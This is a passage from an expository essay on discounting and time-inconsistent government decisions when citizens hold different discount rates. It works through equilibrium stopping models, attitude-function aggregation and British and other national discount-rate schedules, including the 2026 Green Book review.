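The result also depends on how equilibrium is defined. Tan and colleagues use the stricter definition, which lets a government try waiting for a short time. Under the looser definition, dismantling the reactor is an equilibrium at any cost level, because nobody can gain by waiting if a successor will act a moment later. The looser definition avoids the problem only because it ignores the short delays that cause it.

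Bodnariu, Christensen and Lindensjö (2022), in *Local time pushed mixed stopping and smooth fit for time-inconsistent stopping problems*, keep the stricter definition but allow the government to act at random. They prove that an equilibrium then always exists in Tan and colleagues' problem. When their method is applied to our pair at 5% volatility, the government keeps the reactor while upkeep costs less than about £2.8 million a year and dismantles it immediately at £4 million or more. Between these limits it dismantles at random, with a probability of about 5% a year when upkeep is £3 million and 14% a year when it is £3.5 million, plus an additional chance whenever the cost touches the lower limit.

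The lottery works because it makes each government indifferent between acting now and waiting. Later governments are likely enough to act that waiting isn't disastrous, but not so likely that waiting is clearly better. A minister could hardly defend such a rule in public, but from the outside it would look much like ordinary procrastination. A reactor that cost about £3 million a year might stand for decades and then be demolished without any obvious change in its costs.

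## What changes when a government leans towards older or younger citizens?

Linear aggregation counts a pound of one citizen's valuation the same as a pound of another's. A government might instead want to lean towards citizens with high discount rates or towards those with low ones. The stopping model of Deng and colleagues allows for both, and they describe the high-rate citizens as older. Leaning can change the value of a distant benefit by a factor of more than a hundred. But when the government is deciding when to end the research programme, leaning mostly changes its plans and often doesn't affect the threshold that later governments will keep.

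### The attitude function

In the model, the government applies an increasing function φ, the attitude function, to each citizen's valuation and then takes the average. If it ends the programme at a random time τ and receives a payoff g(X_τ), it looks for the rule that maximises

average over citizens of φ(E[e^(-rτ) g(X_τ)]),

where r is the citizen's discount rate and E is the expected value. If φ(x) = x, this is linear aggregation.

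A small change in a citizen's valuation v changes the average in proportion to φ′(v), the slope of φ at v. A concave φ, whose slope falls as v rises, therefore gives more weight to low valuations, while a convex φ gives more weight to high ones. When a project pays off later, the citizen with the high discount rate has the lower valuation, so a concave φ leans towards that citizen.

A government must choose between £100 million today and £1 billion in a hundred years. The patient citizen values the later sum at £368 million and the impatient one at £0.9 million. If φ is the square root, an extra pound of the impatient citizen's valuation counts about twenty times as much as an extra pound of the patient one's. The government averages the square roots of the two valuations and squares the result, which gives £101 million. It therefore narrowly prefers the later sum. Under linear aggregation,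 it would value that sum at £184 million.

The usual measure of how strongly φ leans is -φ″(x)/φ′(x). (Deng and colleagues print φ instead of φ′ in the denominator, which must be a slip, because adding a constant to φ would then change the measure without changing any decision.) As the measure grows without limit, the government comes to consider only the lowest valuation. For a payoff that is never negative, this means discounting at the highest rate in the group, 7% in our example. It would then keep to its plans, but only by ignoring the patient citizen.

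### A theory of ambiguity, applied to citizens

The formula comes from research on people who don't know the odds they face. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, study a decision maker who considers several probability models possible. For each model, they calculate the expected utility of an option and apply φ to it. The decision maker then averages the results, weighting each model by how credible it seems.

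Suppose a bet pays £100 if a new drug works. One model puts the chance at 20% and an equally credible one puts it at 80%. If utility is proportional to money, the bet is worth £20 under the first model and £80 under the second. A decision maker with a linear φ would value it at £50, the same as a bet with a known 50% chance. If φ is a square root, the value is £45. The £5 difference reflects a dislike of not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

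Klibanoff and colleagues emphasise that their model separates how much ambiguity someone perceives from how much they mind it. This separation is also useful for discount rates, since a survey could in principle establish the mix of rates among citizens, whereas the government chooses the shape of φ.

The justification is harder to carry over to disagreement between citizens. Someone unsure about a drug has reason to be cautious because one of the models may be badly wrong. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the theory a foundation in the special case where the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. Our two citizens differ only in their values, which no data can settle, so the government can't defend a concave φ as protection against choosing the wrong rate.

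A government that gives extra weight to citizens who place little value on distant benefits could perhaps defend this as fair, because it helps avoid projects that some citizens value highly and others hardly at all. But a citizen may value a distant benefit little only because they think the distant future should count for little, not because they are poor or badly treated. It isn't obvious why that opinion should get extra weight.

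Deng and colleagues note that their formula can also describe one person who is unsure about their own discount rate. The original reasoning fits that case better, at least if the person thinks there is a correct rate to find.

### What leaning does to the rate for a sure payment

The effect is easiest to see for a fixed payment B at a known date t. Let φ(x) = x^p/p. A power p of 1 gives linear aggregation, lower powers lean towards low valuations and higher ones towards high valuations. Citizen i values the payment at Be^(-rᵢt). The government values it at the immediate sum V that gives the same average:

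V^p/p = average of (Be^(-rᵢt))^p/p.

Multiplying by p and taking the p-th root gives V = B × D(t), where

D(t) = (average of e^(-prᵢt))^(1/p).

When p is very small, the average is close to 1 - pr̄t, where r̄ is the mean rate, and its p-th root approaches e^(-r̄t). This limit, which corresponds to φ(x) = ln x, is the geometric mean of the citizens' discount factors and gives a constant rate of 4%. Chambers, Echenique and Miller also arrived at the geometric mean.

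For our two citizens, the attitude function affects the average rate and the present value of £1 billion in a hundred years as follows.

| Attitude function | 30 years | 100 years | 200 years | £1 billion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | 2.11% | 1.35% | 1.17% | £260m |
| p = 1 (linear) | 2.80% | 1.69% | 1.35% | £184m |
| p = ½ | 3.35% | 2.29% | 1.69% | £101m |
| Logarithm | 4.00% | 4.00% | 4.00% | £18m |
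| p = -1 | 5.20% | 6.31% | 6.65% | £1.8m |

The rates repeat along the diagonals because the average rate depends on p and t only through their product. Taking logarithms of D(t) shows that the average rate over t years with power p equals the linear rate over pt years. A government that uses the square root (p = 1/2) therefore discounts a benefit 100 years away at the rate that linear aggregation would use for a benefit 50 years away.

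With p = -1, the discount factor is 1 divided by the average of e^(rᵢt). Gollier proposed this rule, which averages future values instead of present ones, as an alternative to Weitzman's. The two original rules in the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle therefore belong to one family and differ only in how much weight they give to low valuations.

Whatever the government's lean, p, the average rate starts at the citizens' mean rate, r̄. Over a short horizon t, it is approximately r̄ - ½pvt, where v is the variance of the citizens' rates, so the lean matters little at first. A benefit of £1 billion in ten years is worth £730 million today with p = 2 and £641 million with p = -1. For a benefit a century away, the value with p = 2 is about 140 times the value with p = -1.

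The direction of the lean also determines which way the government's plans can reverse. With a positive p, the rate falls with the horizon, so the government may plan to wait for a later payment and then take the earlier one, as in the land sale. With a negative p, it can plan to take the earlier payment and then decide to wait. Suppose the developer offers £100 million in year 30 or £160 million in year 40. A government with p = -1 values the earlier sale at £21.0 million today and the later one at £17.8 million, so it plans to sell in year 30. But in year 30 it values the later sale at £102.6 million, so it puts off selling. Only the logarithm avoids both kinds of reversal here.

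### Planning to end the research programme

The research programme has no fixed end date, so the government plans to end it when its value, X, reaches a threshold. Ending the programme still pays £100 million minus X. The patient citizen would still like to stop at 41.4 and the impatient one at 65.2. A government that could bind its successors would choose one of the following thresholds, depending on its attitude function and the current value of X.

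| Value of the programme now | p = 2 | p = 1 (linear) | Logarithm | p = -1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 42.5 | 47.1 | 56.3 | 62.0 |
| 100 | 46.7 | 51.8 | 56.3 | 59.4 |
| 80 | 50.0 | 53.6 | 56.3 | 58.2 |
| 60 | 55.2 | 55.8 | 56.3 | 56.7 |

A government that leans more towards the impatient citizen plans to stop the programme sooner. When the programme's value is 200, the planned stopping thresholds range from 42.5 to 62.0, but they converge to 56.3 as the value falls. A government with p = -1 keeps lowering its threshold, so it runs the programme longer than it intended, while one with p = 1 or 2 ends it sooner than it intended.

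If the government averages the logarithms of citizens' valuations, its plan never changes. The logarithm of a citizen's valuation is ln(K - a) + f(r) × ln(a/x), where K is the £100 million, a is the threshold, x is the current value and f(r) measures how strongly the citizen discounts the random wait. Averaging this over the citizens only replaces f(r) with its mean, 1.289. The government therefore chooses among threshold rules as a single person with a discount rate of 3.32% would, since f equals 1.289 at that rate. This rate is lower than the 4% for a sure payment because f rises less than proportionally with the discount rate.

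### Mild, weak and strong equilibria

A government that can't bind its successors has to find a threshold they will keep. Deng and colleagues search for one by repeated improvement. They start with any rule and suppose that all later governments will follow it. At each value of X, today's government compares stopping at once with waiting for the rule to take effect. They add that value to the set at which the programme ends if the government prefers to stop, leave it out if it prefers to wait, and keep what the rule already prescribes if it is indifferent. They then repeat the comparison with the new rule. A rule that this process leaves unchanged is an equilibrium.

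If everyone expects later governments to stop at 41.4, the patient citizen's choice, then under linear aggregation a government would rather stop immediately at any programme value between 41.4 and 67.5. The rule therefore becomes "stop at 67.5 or below". No government wants to change that rule at the next step, so the search ends there. If the search starts from the planned threshold of 51.8 instead, it ends at 59.8.

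Both results are equilibria, but neither is the best available, because the two citizens' average valuation is higher with a threshold of 56.3. The method comes from *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2018), which compares its steps to levels of strategic reasoning in game theory. Huang and Nguyen-Huu point out that the method assigns each decision maker a particular equilibrium based on their initial behaviour. It explains how a government might arrive at a stable rule, but gives no reason to expect that the rule will be a good one.

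Mathematicians call the looser definition of equilibrium from the previous section a mild equilibrium, and every threshold from 56.3 to 100 satisfies it. The stricter definition, a weak equilibrium, also rules out gains proportional to the length of a very short wait. Bayraktar, Zhang and Zhou (2019) discuss a third kind, the strong equilibrium, under which a sufficiently short wait must bring no gain at all.

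Deng and colleagues call a mild equilibrium optimal if no other gives a higher value at any starting point. This standard is demanding because the same rule must be best whether a government finds the programme at 60 or at 200.

### Why the lean drops out at the threshold

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the lowest equilibrium threshold is optimal. These require the attitude function φ to be smooth and strictly increasing, and xφ′(x) not to fall as x rises. The optimal threshold is then the same as under linear aggregation (56.3 in our example), whatever the exact shape of φ. If φ is also concave, they prove that this equilibrium is weak as well as mild.

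To see why φ disappears, compare waiting with stopping when X is just above the threshold a. Waiting is worth

average of φ((K - a)(a/x)^f(r)),

and its slope at x = a is -φ′(K - a) × (K - a) × f̄/a, where f̄ is the average of f(r). Stopping is worth φ(K - x), with slope -φ′(K - a). At the lowest equilibrium threshold the two slopes are equal. The factor φ′(K - a) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

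(K - a) × f̄/a = 1,

which is the equation for linear aggregation.

The factor is the same for everyone because both citizens value an immediate payoff at £43.7 million. An attitude function can favour low valuations over high ones only when they differ.

The condition on xφ′(x) is needed for starting points further away, where the valuations do differ. This expression measures how much φ rises when x rises by 1%. The condition therefore allows the government to give more weight to a £1 rise in a low valuation than to a £1 rise in a high one, but it does not allow the same preference when both valuations rise by 1%.

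Raising the threshold by £1 million from £56.3 million lowers the patient citizen's valuation by about 1% and raises the impatient citizen's by about 1%, wherever X starts. The patient citizen has the higher valuation, so a government that meets the condition gives that citizen's 1% loss at least as much weight as the other's 1% gain and has no reason to raise the threshold. With the logarithm, the borderline case, the two changes count equally.

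Deng and colleagues are inconsistent about which powers qualify. One remark gives the range as 0 < p ≤ 1, while a later one allows any p below 1 except 0, which includes negative powers. For φ(x) = x^p/p, xφ′(x) equals x^p, which falls as x rises if p is negative. The theorem therefore doesn't cover negative powers, and the example shows that its conclusion fails for them.

With p = -1, thresholds of 56.3 and 59.4 are both mild equilibria. If the programme is worth 100, the government values the 56.3 threshold at £19.73 million and the 59.4 threshold at £19.83 million. If the programme is worth 58, waiting for its value to fall to 56.3 is worth £42.05 million, while the 59.4 threshold ends the programme at once for £42 million. Neither threshold is better from both starting points, and no other equilibrium does at least as well as both, so no optimal equilibrium exists. The smallest equilibrium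 is still 56.3.

They also give φ(x) = -e^(-px), with p positive, as a function that violates the condition, because xφ′(x) rises until x reaches 1/p and then falls. But no payoff in this problem can exceed K, and the proof uses φ only up to that point. When K is 100, -e^(-x/100) is therefore acceptable, and a government using it would also stop at 56.3.

The theorem also covers convex functions, so a government that leans towards patient citizens gets the same threshold as one that leans moderately towards impatient ones. Deng and colleagues prove the result for Bessel processes as well as geometric Brownian motion. One example of a Bessel process is the distance between a fixed point and a particle moving at random in three dimensions.

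### When leaning still matters

The attitude function can still affect which equilibrium a government reaches. A search that starts at 41.4 ends at 67.5 with a linear φ but at 70.5 with a logarithmic one. The function also affects the threshold a government plans when it can pass a binding law, as the earlier table shows. A patient citizen who distrusts the government's attitude has a reason to oppose such a law, because without it, a government that looks ahead and picks the best equilibrium will stop at 56.3 whatever its attitude.

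A government that wants to favour one group at the moment of decision has to change the citizens' weights. If the impatient citizen had 70% of the weight, f̄ would rise to 1.522 and the threshold to 60.3. Changing the weights works because they still have an effect when everyone values the payoff equally, whereas the attitude function does not. The programme's end date can therefore depend on whether older voters have influence through their numbers or through a sympathetic government.

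The lean also matters if citizens disagree about the value of what remains after the project ends. Suppose that closing the programme frees a building that the town can let for £1 million a year for ever, in addition to the original payoff. The rent is worth £100 million to the patient citizen and £14 million to the impatient one. The patient citizen would now stop at 82.8 and the impatient one at 74.5. The equilibrium threshold is 77.6 under linear aggregation and 75.8 under logarithmic aggregation, which leans towards the citizen who values the rent less.

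Company dividends raise the same issue, because a company normally keeps operating after it pays one. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) applies an attitude function φ to shareholders with different discount rates. The company can pay a lump sum at any time, and the equilibrium condition depends on both the mix of rates and φ. A payment changes what each shareholder expects from the future, so it can also change the weight φ′ that the planner gives each rate. The research programme avoids this only because it ends with a single immediate payment.

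Leaning towards older or younger citizens doesn't help with the old reactor either. Tan and colleagues showed that the government may have no stable threshold for dismantling it when upkeep costs are steady. Every citizen puts the cost at £100 million at the moment of dismantling, so a smooth attitude function cancels out of the test for short delays, as it does in the research programme. With volatility at 5%, each government would still prefer to leave the job to the next one, whichever citizen it favoured.

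### A limit on how much each valuation counts

Deng and colleagues use φ(x) = min(x, α) to show what can happen when the theorem's condition fails. The government counts each citizen's valuation up to a cap α and ignores anything above it. For example, a government might want every citizen to value the outcome at £20 million or more, and not care how far anyone exceeds that. If the cap is high enough, the smallest equilibrium is still optimal, but lower caps give different results.

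In one of their examples, f(r) is 0 for half the citizens and 2 for the other half, which gives discount rates of 0% and 8% with our drift and volatility. The payoff from stopping is 1 minus the project's value, and the cap is 1/5, or £20 million when K is £100 million. Linear aggregation would give an optimal threshold of 50.

With the cap, stopping at any value up to 80 pays at least £20 million, so it counts as the full £20 million for everyone. A government will wait at those values only if waiting also gives each citizen at least £20 million. The citizen who doesn't discount is no obstacle, because a delay costs that citizen nothing. For the other citizen, the hardest case is when X is 80, which requires

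(100 - a) × (a/80)² ≥ 20.

This holds for thresholds between 51.2 and 80. The smallest equilibrium threshold is therefore 51.2, but the optimal one is 66.7. From any starting point above 80, the citizen who doesn't discount has already reached the cap under either threshold, so the government can only raise the average by pleasing the other citizen, whose ideal threshold is 66.7. If the programme is worth 100, the average is £17.4 million with a threshold of 66.7 and £16.4 million with a threshold of 51.2.

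Deng and colleagues describe this as the first example in the literature in which the optimal equilibrium isn't the intersection of all the equilibria. It is also an extreme form of leaning, because one citizen decides the outcome as soon as the other reaches the cap.

In another example, f(r) is 1 or 2, corresponding to discount rates of 2% and 8%, and the cap is £25 million. The smallest equilibrium threshold is now 57.6. The average valuations, in millions of pounds, are as follows.

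| Value of the programme now | Stop at 57.6 | Stop at 66.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 23.5 | 24.1 |
| 200 | 7.9 | 7.4 |

When the programme's value is 80, the more patient citizen has reached the cap with either threshold, so the government prefers the impatient citizen's ideal. At 200, neither citizen has reached the cap, and the patient citizen's preference for a lower threshold outweighs the impatient citizen's preference. No equilibrium is best from both starting points, so an optimal one doesn't exist. The government can find rules that its successors will keep, but any choice among them favours those who find the programme at one value over those who find it at another.

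These examples break Deng and colleagues' assumption that an attitude function is strictly increasing, because min(x, α) is flat above the cap. The flat part matters in the example with rates of 0% and 8%. Adding a very small multiple of x makes the function strictly increasing, and a threshold near 66.7 still beats the smallest one from most starting points above 80. But the citizen who doesn't discount then cares slightly about a lower threshold even after reaching the cap, and how much this matters depends on where X starts. The best threshold therefore varies a little with the starting point, so an optimal equilibrium no longer exists.

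When a government leans strongly towards one age group, the smallest equilibrium can be a poor choice. This result is more robust than the result that a different equilibrium can be optimal, which seems to require a function with a flat part or some other special feature.

### Does a concave function favour older citizens?

Deng and colleagues write that a decision maker with a more concave φ acts more on behalf of "the older members who are more impatient". Their mathematics doesn't include age, however, and the experiments on money find that older people are, if anything, very slightly more patient. On that evidence, a concave φ would lean towards the young, but so weakly that neither age label is very useful.

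Even as a claim about patience, the description holds only for delayed benefits. A concave φ favours whoever values an option least. If the option brings a delayed cost, that is the patient citizen, who discounts the cost less.

Suppose a power station would bring the town £100 million now but leave a £1 billion clean-up in a hundred years. Its costs and benefits are those of the flood barrier with the signs reversed. The barrier is worth £268 million to the patient citizen after its cost and minus £99 million to the impatient one, so the power station is worth minus £268 million and plus £99 million to them respectively. Powers and logarithms don't work for negative valuations, but φ(x) = -e^(-x/100) does. The government then values the two projects as follows, in millions of pounds.

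| Attitude function | Flood barrier | Power station |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 84 | -84 |
| Concave, -e^(-x/100) | -32 | -201 |
| Convex, e^(x/100) | 201 | 32 |

The government with the concave function rejects both projects, the barrier because the impatient citizen objects and the power station because the patient citizen does. With the convex function it accepts both, although the two projects together cancel out exactly. A government that really favoured impatient citizens would reject the barrier and build the power station. The attitude function describes how the government treats disagreement itself, and a concave one mainly favours the status quo. For nuclear waste, where the costs come late, a government that supposedly leans towards older citizens would protect the distant future most strictly.

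The decision can also depend on what officials include in a valuation. With a logarithmic φ, the government values £1 billion in a century at only £18 million, so it prefers £100 million today. Now suppose the town will also receive £500 million today whichever option it chooses. The patient citizen values the £500 million and the later payment together at £868 million, and the impatient one values them at £501 million. The government's valuation is the geometric mean, £659 million. This is more than the £600 million the town would get by taking both sums today, so the government switches to the later payment.

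Linear aggregation doesn't have this problem, because a common payment adds the same amount to both sides. With any other attitude function, a government needs a rule about whether to judge each project alone or as part of the whole budget. Without one, ministers could get the answer they wanted by choosing what to include.

Another limitation of applying the model to conflicts between generations is that it keeps the mix of discount rates fixed forever. This could describe a population with a stable age structure, in which new young people replace those who grow old. But the citizens in the model never age, and their individual rates stay constant. If people became more impatient as they got older, each person would have their own reason to abandon earlier plans, in addition to the reversals that averaging causes.

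The assumption matters because the programme can last for decades. If it is worth 100 today and the threshold is 56.3, it has about a one-in-three chance of still running in fifty years. Few of today's older citizens will be alive by then, and many of the people deciding whether to close it will have been born after it began. If impatient citizens made up half the population at the start and 70% later, successive governments would want different thresholds even with a linear φ. Each government would have to predict how the population will change, as well as how its successors will respond to the programme's value.

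## What do governments do, and could their schedules reverse a decision?

Government manuals are much simpler than these models and give officials a single schedule of discount rates. None of the schedules described below comes from averaging citizens' views. But some of them set lower rates for years further in the future, and officials usually count those years from the date of each appraisal. A government that appraises the same choice again later can therefore reverse its own decision, much as a planner who averages citizens' rates can.

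### The British schedule

Britain adopted a falling schedule of discount rates in 2003, when the Treasury began basing them on social time preference instead of opportunity cost. It set the rate at 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Since 2018 officials have left anything that happens after year 125 out of a project's present value.

In their review of 30 June 2026, Freeman and Groom recommended lower rates. All of these are forward rates, compounded once a year.

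| Schedule | Years 1–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | £1 in year 30 | £1 in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain from 2003 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 35.6p | 5.1p |
| Proposed, standard projects | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | 41.2p | 7.8p |
| Proposed, social insurance projects | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | 64.0p | 33.9p |

The standard proposal raises the value of a benefit in year 100 by about half. The flood barrier's £1 billion benefit would be worth £78 million instead of £51 million, which is still less than its £100 million cost.

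The 3% consists of a 2% base rate and one point for risk. With pure time preference at 0.5%, an elasticity of 1.25 and growth of 1.5%, the Ramsey rule gives 2.375%. Freeman and Groom subtract half a point because the possibility of rare economic disasters gives a cautious society a reason to save, which leaves 1.875%. They round this up to 2% after comparing it with other evidence, including the yields on inflation-linked government bonds. They add the point for risk because most public projects bring larger benefits when people are well off and need them less.

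Social insurance projects, by contrast, bring the greatest benefits when the whole of society is in serious trouble. Examples are preparations for a pandemic and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. Freeman and Groom therefore subtract half a point from the discount rate for these projects instead of adding a point.

This label would raise the value of the flood barrier's benefit from £78 million to £339 million. An ordinary barrier probably wouldn't qualify, since a local flood can happen in good times and does more damage in a rich town. But any department with a long project would have a strong incentive to claim that the project insures society, which may be why Freeman and Groom would allow the lower rate only with the Treasury's consent.

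Beyond year 125, officials would stop using a standard schedule, because small errors in the rate compound over such long periods until they dominate the result. Officials would instead carry out an explicit welfare analysis, which directly estimates how the project affects people's wellbeing. Freeman and Groom recommend the same for the largest and most complex projects, and say that nuclear decommissioning may need it too.

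### What the Treasury accepted

The Treasury was free to reject any of the review's recommendations. On 4 September 2026 it announced that it would cut the main rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) reports that it published a 19-page response to the review on 28 October, the day of the Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

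The headline rate is therefore now 3%, though departments need time to update their own manuals. On 5 November the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018), which gives the standard values for transport appraisals, still listed the discount rate changes as forthcoming. The calculations below use the full schedule that Freeman and Groom proposed.

A new schedule can change the verdict on a project even if nothing about the project has changed. Suppose a bypass costs £100 million now and brings benefits of £3.75 million a year for sixty years. Those benefits are worth £95 million under the 2003 schedule and £106 million under the proposed one, so the bypass fails under the first and passes under the second. This reversal is not time inconsistency, because the government has changed its rule and would have passed the bypass from the start under the new one.

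A new rate changes the valuation of a commitment the government has already made, but not the payments. In September an MP asked how the cut would affect the cost of Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), was that the payments remain £101 million a year in today's money and only the rate in the present value calculation has changed. If the payments were level over the whole period, their present value would be £2.9 billion under the 2003 schedule and £3.3 billion under the proposed one.

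### Does disagreement between citizens make the rate fall?

Disagreement over the discount rate plays no direct part in the British schedule. Freeman and Groom derive the rate's fall over time from uncertainty about economic growth. The Treasury's 2003 schedule came from older models fitted to American interest rates, so they worked out the schedule again using British consumption data from 1830 to 2025.

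The standard model, in which growth varies around a known mean and shocks fade gradually, produced hardly any decline in the discount rate because British growth shocks are too small and fade too quickly. The rate fell strongly only in a model with uncertainty about the growth regime, where the economy might settle into a long period of slower growth than people are used to. That model lowers the forward rate by 0.75 percentage points over a century and little after that. The proposed standard schedule falls by the same amount, from 3% to 2.25%.

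They treat pure time preference differently. They consider both 0% and 0.5% plausible, choose 0.5% based on expert opinion and what evidence there is, and apply it at every horizon. They think a present value should reflect the Treasury's "single best view" of social welfare, so they would also remove tests that repeat the calculation at other discount rates.

Shortly before this recommendation, the February 2026 edition of the Green Book had moved in the other direction, advising officials to run an additional sensitivity test on the discount rate. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2026) set out plans to add the test to transport guidance in May.

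The argument for a single rate is that it stops ministers from picking whichever result they like. But the choice between 0% and 0.5% for pure time preference can decide whether a project passes. At 0%, with nothing else changed, each rate in the proposed schedule would be half a percentage point lower, and the flood barrier would pass because its benefit would be worth £127 million instead of £78 million. A government that gave the two ethical views equal weight and averaged the present values would get £102 million, which is just enough to build it.

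CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, a submission from a research centre at the London School of Economics, was among those supporting a rate of zero during the review. Freeman and Groom propose that officials show how a project's undiscounted costs and benefits are spread over time, so that people can debate fairness between generations separately. This would give ministers useful information, but it wouldn't show them whether the decision on a project depends on a disputed half a percentage point in the discount rate.

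Averaging these two views would hardly change the shape of the schedule, because the averaged rate of pure time preference would fall only from 0.25% to 0.19% over a century. The average for our two citizens falls by three percentage points over the same period because their rates are much further apart. If the Treasury's experts are right about the plausible range, disagreement about pure time preference mainly affects the level of the discount rate, and uncertainty about growth contributes more to its decline.

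### Other countries

In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House, revised *Circular A-4*, its guidance on appraising regulations. The revision set a discount rate of 2%, and a companion schedule kept it there until 2079 before lowering it in small steps to 1%. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, under which agencies report results at both 3% and 7%. For a narrower set of decisions, such as whether to lease or buy a building, OMB (2026) gives officials market-based rates, which are forecasts of nominal interest rates that it updates every year.

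The Norwegian finance ministry's 2021 circular sets a discount rate of 4% for the first 40 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2% after that. The stated reason for the decline is uncertainty about future returns. France also had a falling schedule, with a risk-free rate that was to drop from 2.5% to 1.5% after 2070. A government advisory body, France Stratégie, replaced it in 2021 with 3.2% for a project of average risk. In 2020, a Dutch government working group recommended a constant 2.25% for most projects. The table applies each set of rates to £1 received in a hundred years.

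| Guidance | Rates | Value of £1 in year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, proposed in 2026 | 3.0%, 2.5%, 2.25% | 7.8p |
| United States, 2023 (withdrawn) | 2% falling to 1% | about 15p |
| United States, 2003 (reinstated) | 3% and 7% | 5.2p and 0.1p |
| Norway, 2021 | 4%, 3%, 2% | 4.5p |
| France, 2021 | 3.2% | 4.3p |
| Netherlands, 2020 | 2.25% | 10.8p |

Most of the rates include an allowance for risk, but the American 2% did not, so these figures can't be used to rank how much each country cares about the future. The £1 would be worth 21p under the British proposal if its one percentage point for risk were removed, more than under the withdrawn American guidance. The Dutch 2.25% combines a risk-free rate of minus 1% with a risk premium of 3.25%, so all of the discounting comes from the premium. The French rate combines a risk-free rate of 1.2% with a risk premium of 2%.

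The American reversal is the clearest recent case of a new government overturning its predecessor's discount rate. But the two administrations wanted different rules, and neither was following a schedule that had shifted over time.

### Restarting the schedule

In the land sale example, the town can sell for £100 million in year 30 or £130 million in year 40. Under the proposed British schedule, the first option is worth £41.2 million today and the second £41.8 million, so the government plans to wait. If officials appraise the choice again in year 30 and count the years from then, they discount the £130 million over the ten-year wait at 3% instead of 2.5%. It is then worth £96.7 million, less than the £100 million they can get immediately, so they sell.

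HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gives officials a table of discount factors to apply to the costs and benefits in each year of an appraisal. Each new appraisal therefore starts again at the beginning of the table, whatever the calendar date.

The plan would not even last until year 30. After four years, part of the decade between the two sale dates has moved into the 3% band, which is enough to make the earlier sale look better.

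Such reversals can happen only within a limited range of payments. Suppose D(t) is the discount factor for t years, and the town can have A in year s or B in year s + k. It plans to wait but later sells if

D(s)/D(s + k) < B/A < 1/D(k).

The left-hand side is the smallest ratio at which waiting looks worthwhile today, and the right-hand side is the smallest ratio at which it will look worthwhile in year s. For the land sale, with £100 million on offer in year 30, the limits for the payment in year 40 are as follows.

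| Rule | Plans to wait if the payment exceeds | Still waits in year 30 if it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| British schedule from 2003 | £134.4m | £141.1m |
| Proposed British schedule | £128.0m | £134.4m |
| Constant 2.25% | £124.9m | £124.9m |
| Averaging our two citizens | £118.1m | £142.7m |

The proposed schedule reverses the decision over a range about £6 million wide, compared with nearly £25 million when the government averages the two citizens' valuations. The official schedule falls so gently that it can reverse only close decisions. A flat schedule, like the Dutch one, never reverses a decision in this way. Norway's would not reverse this sale, because its rate stays at 4% for forty years, but it could reverse a choice between years 40 and 50.

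The range is wider for longer investments. Under the proposed schedule, the government would plan to invest £100 million in year 75 if the payoff fifty years later exceeded £304 million. When officials restart the schedule in year 75, they will require £398 million. A project paying £350 million could therefore stay in the plan for decades and then fail its final appraisal.

Many projects have benefits large enough to exceed their costs whether or not the government restarts its discount schedule. The second flood barrier costs £100 million in year 30 and prevents £1 billion of damage seventy years later. That benefit is worth £189 million in year 30 if the government keeps the original schedule and £153 million if it starts the schedule again.

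### When is the reversal a real inconsistency?

Whether a schedule could reverse a decision depends on why the rate falls. If it falls because growth is uncertain, the town can plan to decide once it knows more, as with the second flood barrier, and such a plan is consistent over time.

Suppose the town will know by year 30 whether the right rate for the following decade is 2% or 3%, with each equally likely. Waiting for the £130 million will then be worth £106.6 million at 2% and £96.7 million at 3%. If the town learns the rate is 3% and sells, it has kept to its plan, even though waiting looked better when officials compared only the two fixed dates.

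Restarting the schedule in year 30 is right if the evidence on growth looks the same then as it does now. But officials who restart it without checking that evidence may sell even when growth has slowed and waiting has become the better choice. Disagreement between citizens would not be the cause of that mistake.

An expected slowdown in growth is a different case. Freeman and Groom report that many people in their survey forecast a fall in growth from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. With an elasticity of 1.25, this would lower the discount rate by about 0.6 percentage points, most of the 0.75-point decline in the proposed schedule. If growth is going to slow by a certain date, the lower rate should apply to the years after that date, so an official in 2056 should start with a lower rate than one in 2026. Restarting at 3% would ignore a slowdown that had already happened. The five-yearly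 reviews should detect the slowdown, because Freeman and Groom want them to concentrate on growth.

If the rate falls because citizens disagree about how much the future matters, no new evidence will justify the change of plan. That change is the true inconsistency, and the stated reasons for the British schedule do not imply it. A government that mechanically restarts its schedule can still make the same decisions as one that averages its citizens' values, so a reversal alone would not show which the government had done.

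### Have governments reversed plans for this reason?

Clear evidence that a discount-rate schedule had reversed a decision would require two appraisals, made years apart, that used the same options, forecasts and schedule but reached opposite conclusions. Large projects almost never provide such a pair. When the British government cancelled the second phase of the High Speed 2 railway in 2023, for example, costs had risen and travel habits had changed since the original appraisal, so nobody could isolate the effect of counting the schedule's years from a later date.

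The decommissioning of Britain's oldest nuclear power stations is closer to the theory. For years the plan was to seal the Magnox reactors and leave them for several decades before dismantling them. In its 2021 strategy, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for these sites, dropped this general policy and decided to set the timing site by site, with an early start at Trawsfynydd in Wales. The change brought costs forward. In the theory, a government with steady upkeep costs and a falling discount rate should instead be tempted to leave the work to its successors. Ageing buildings and the need to keep skilled workers explain the change better than discounting does.

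The theory therefore has little direct support from national decisions. This lack of support is weak evidence against it, because official schedules can reverse only close decisions, the reversals take years to appear, and other changes would usually hide them.

### Fisheries and climate policy without commitment

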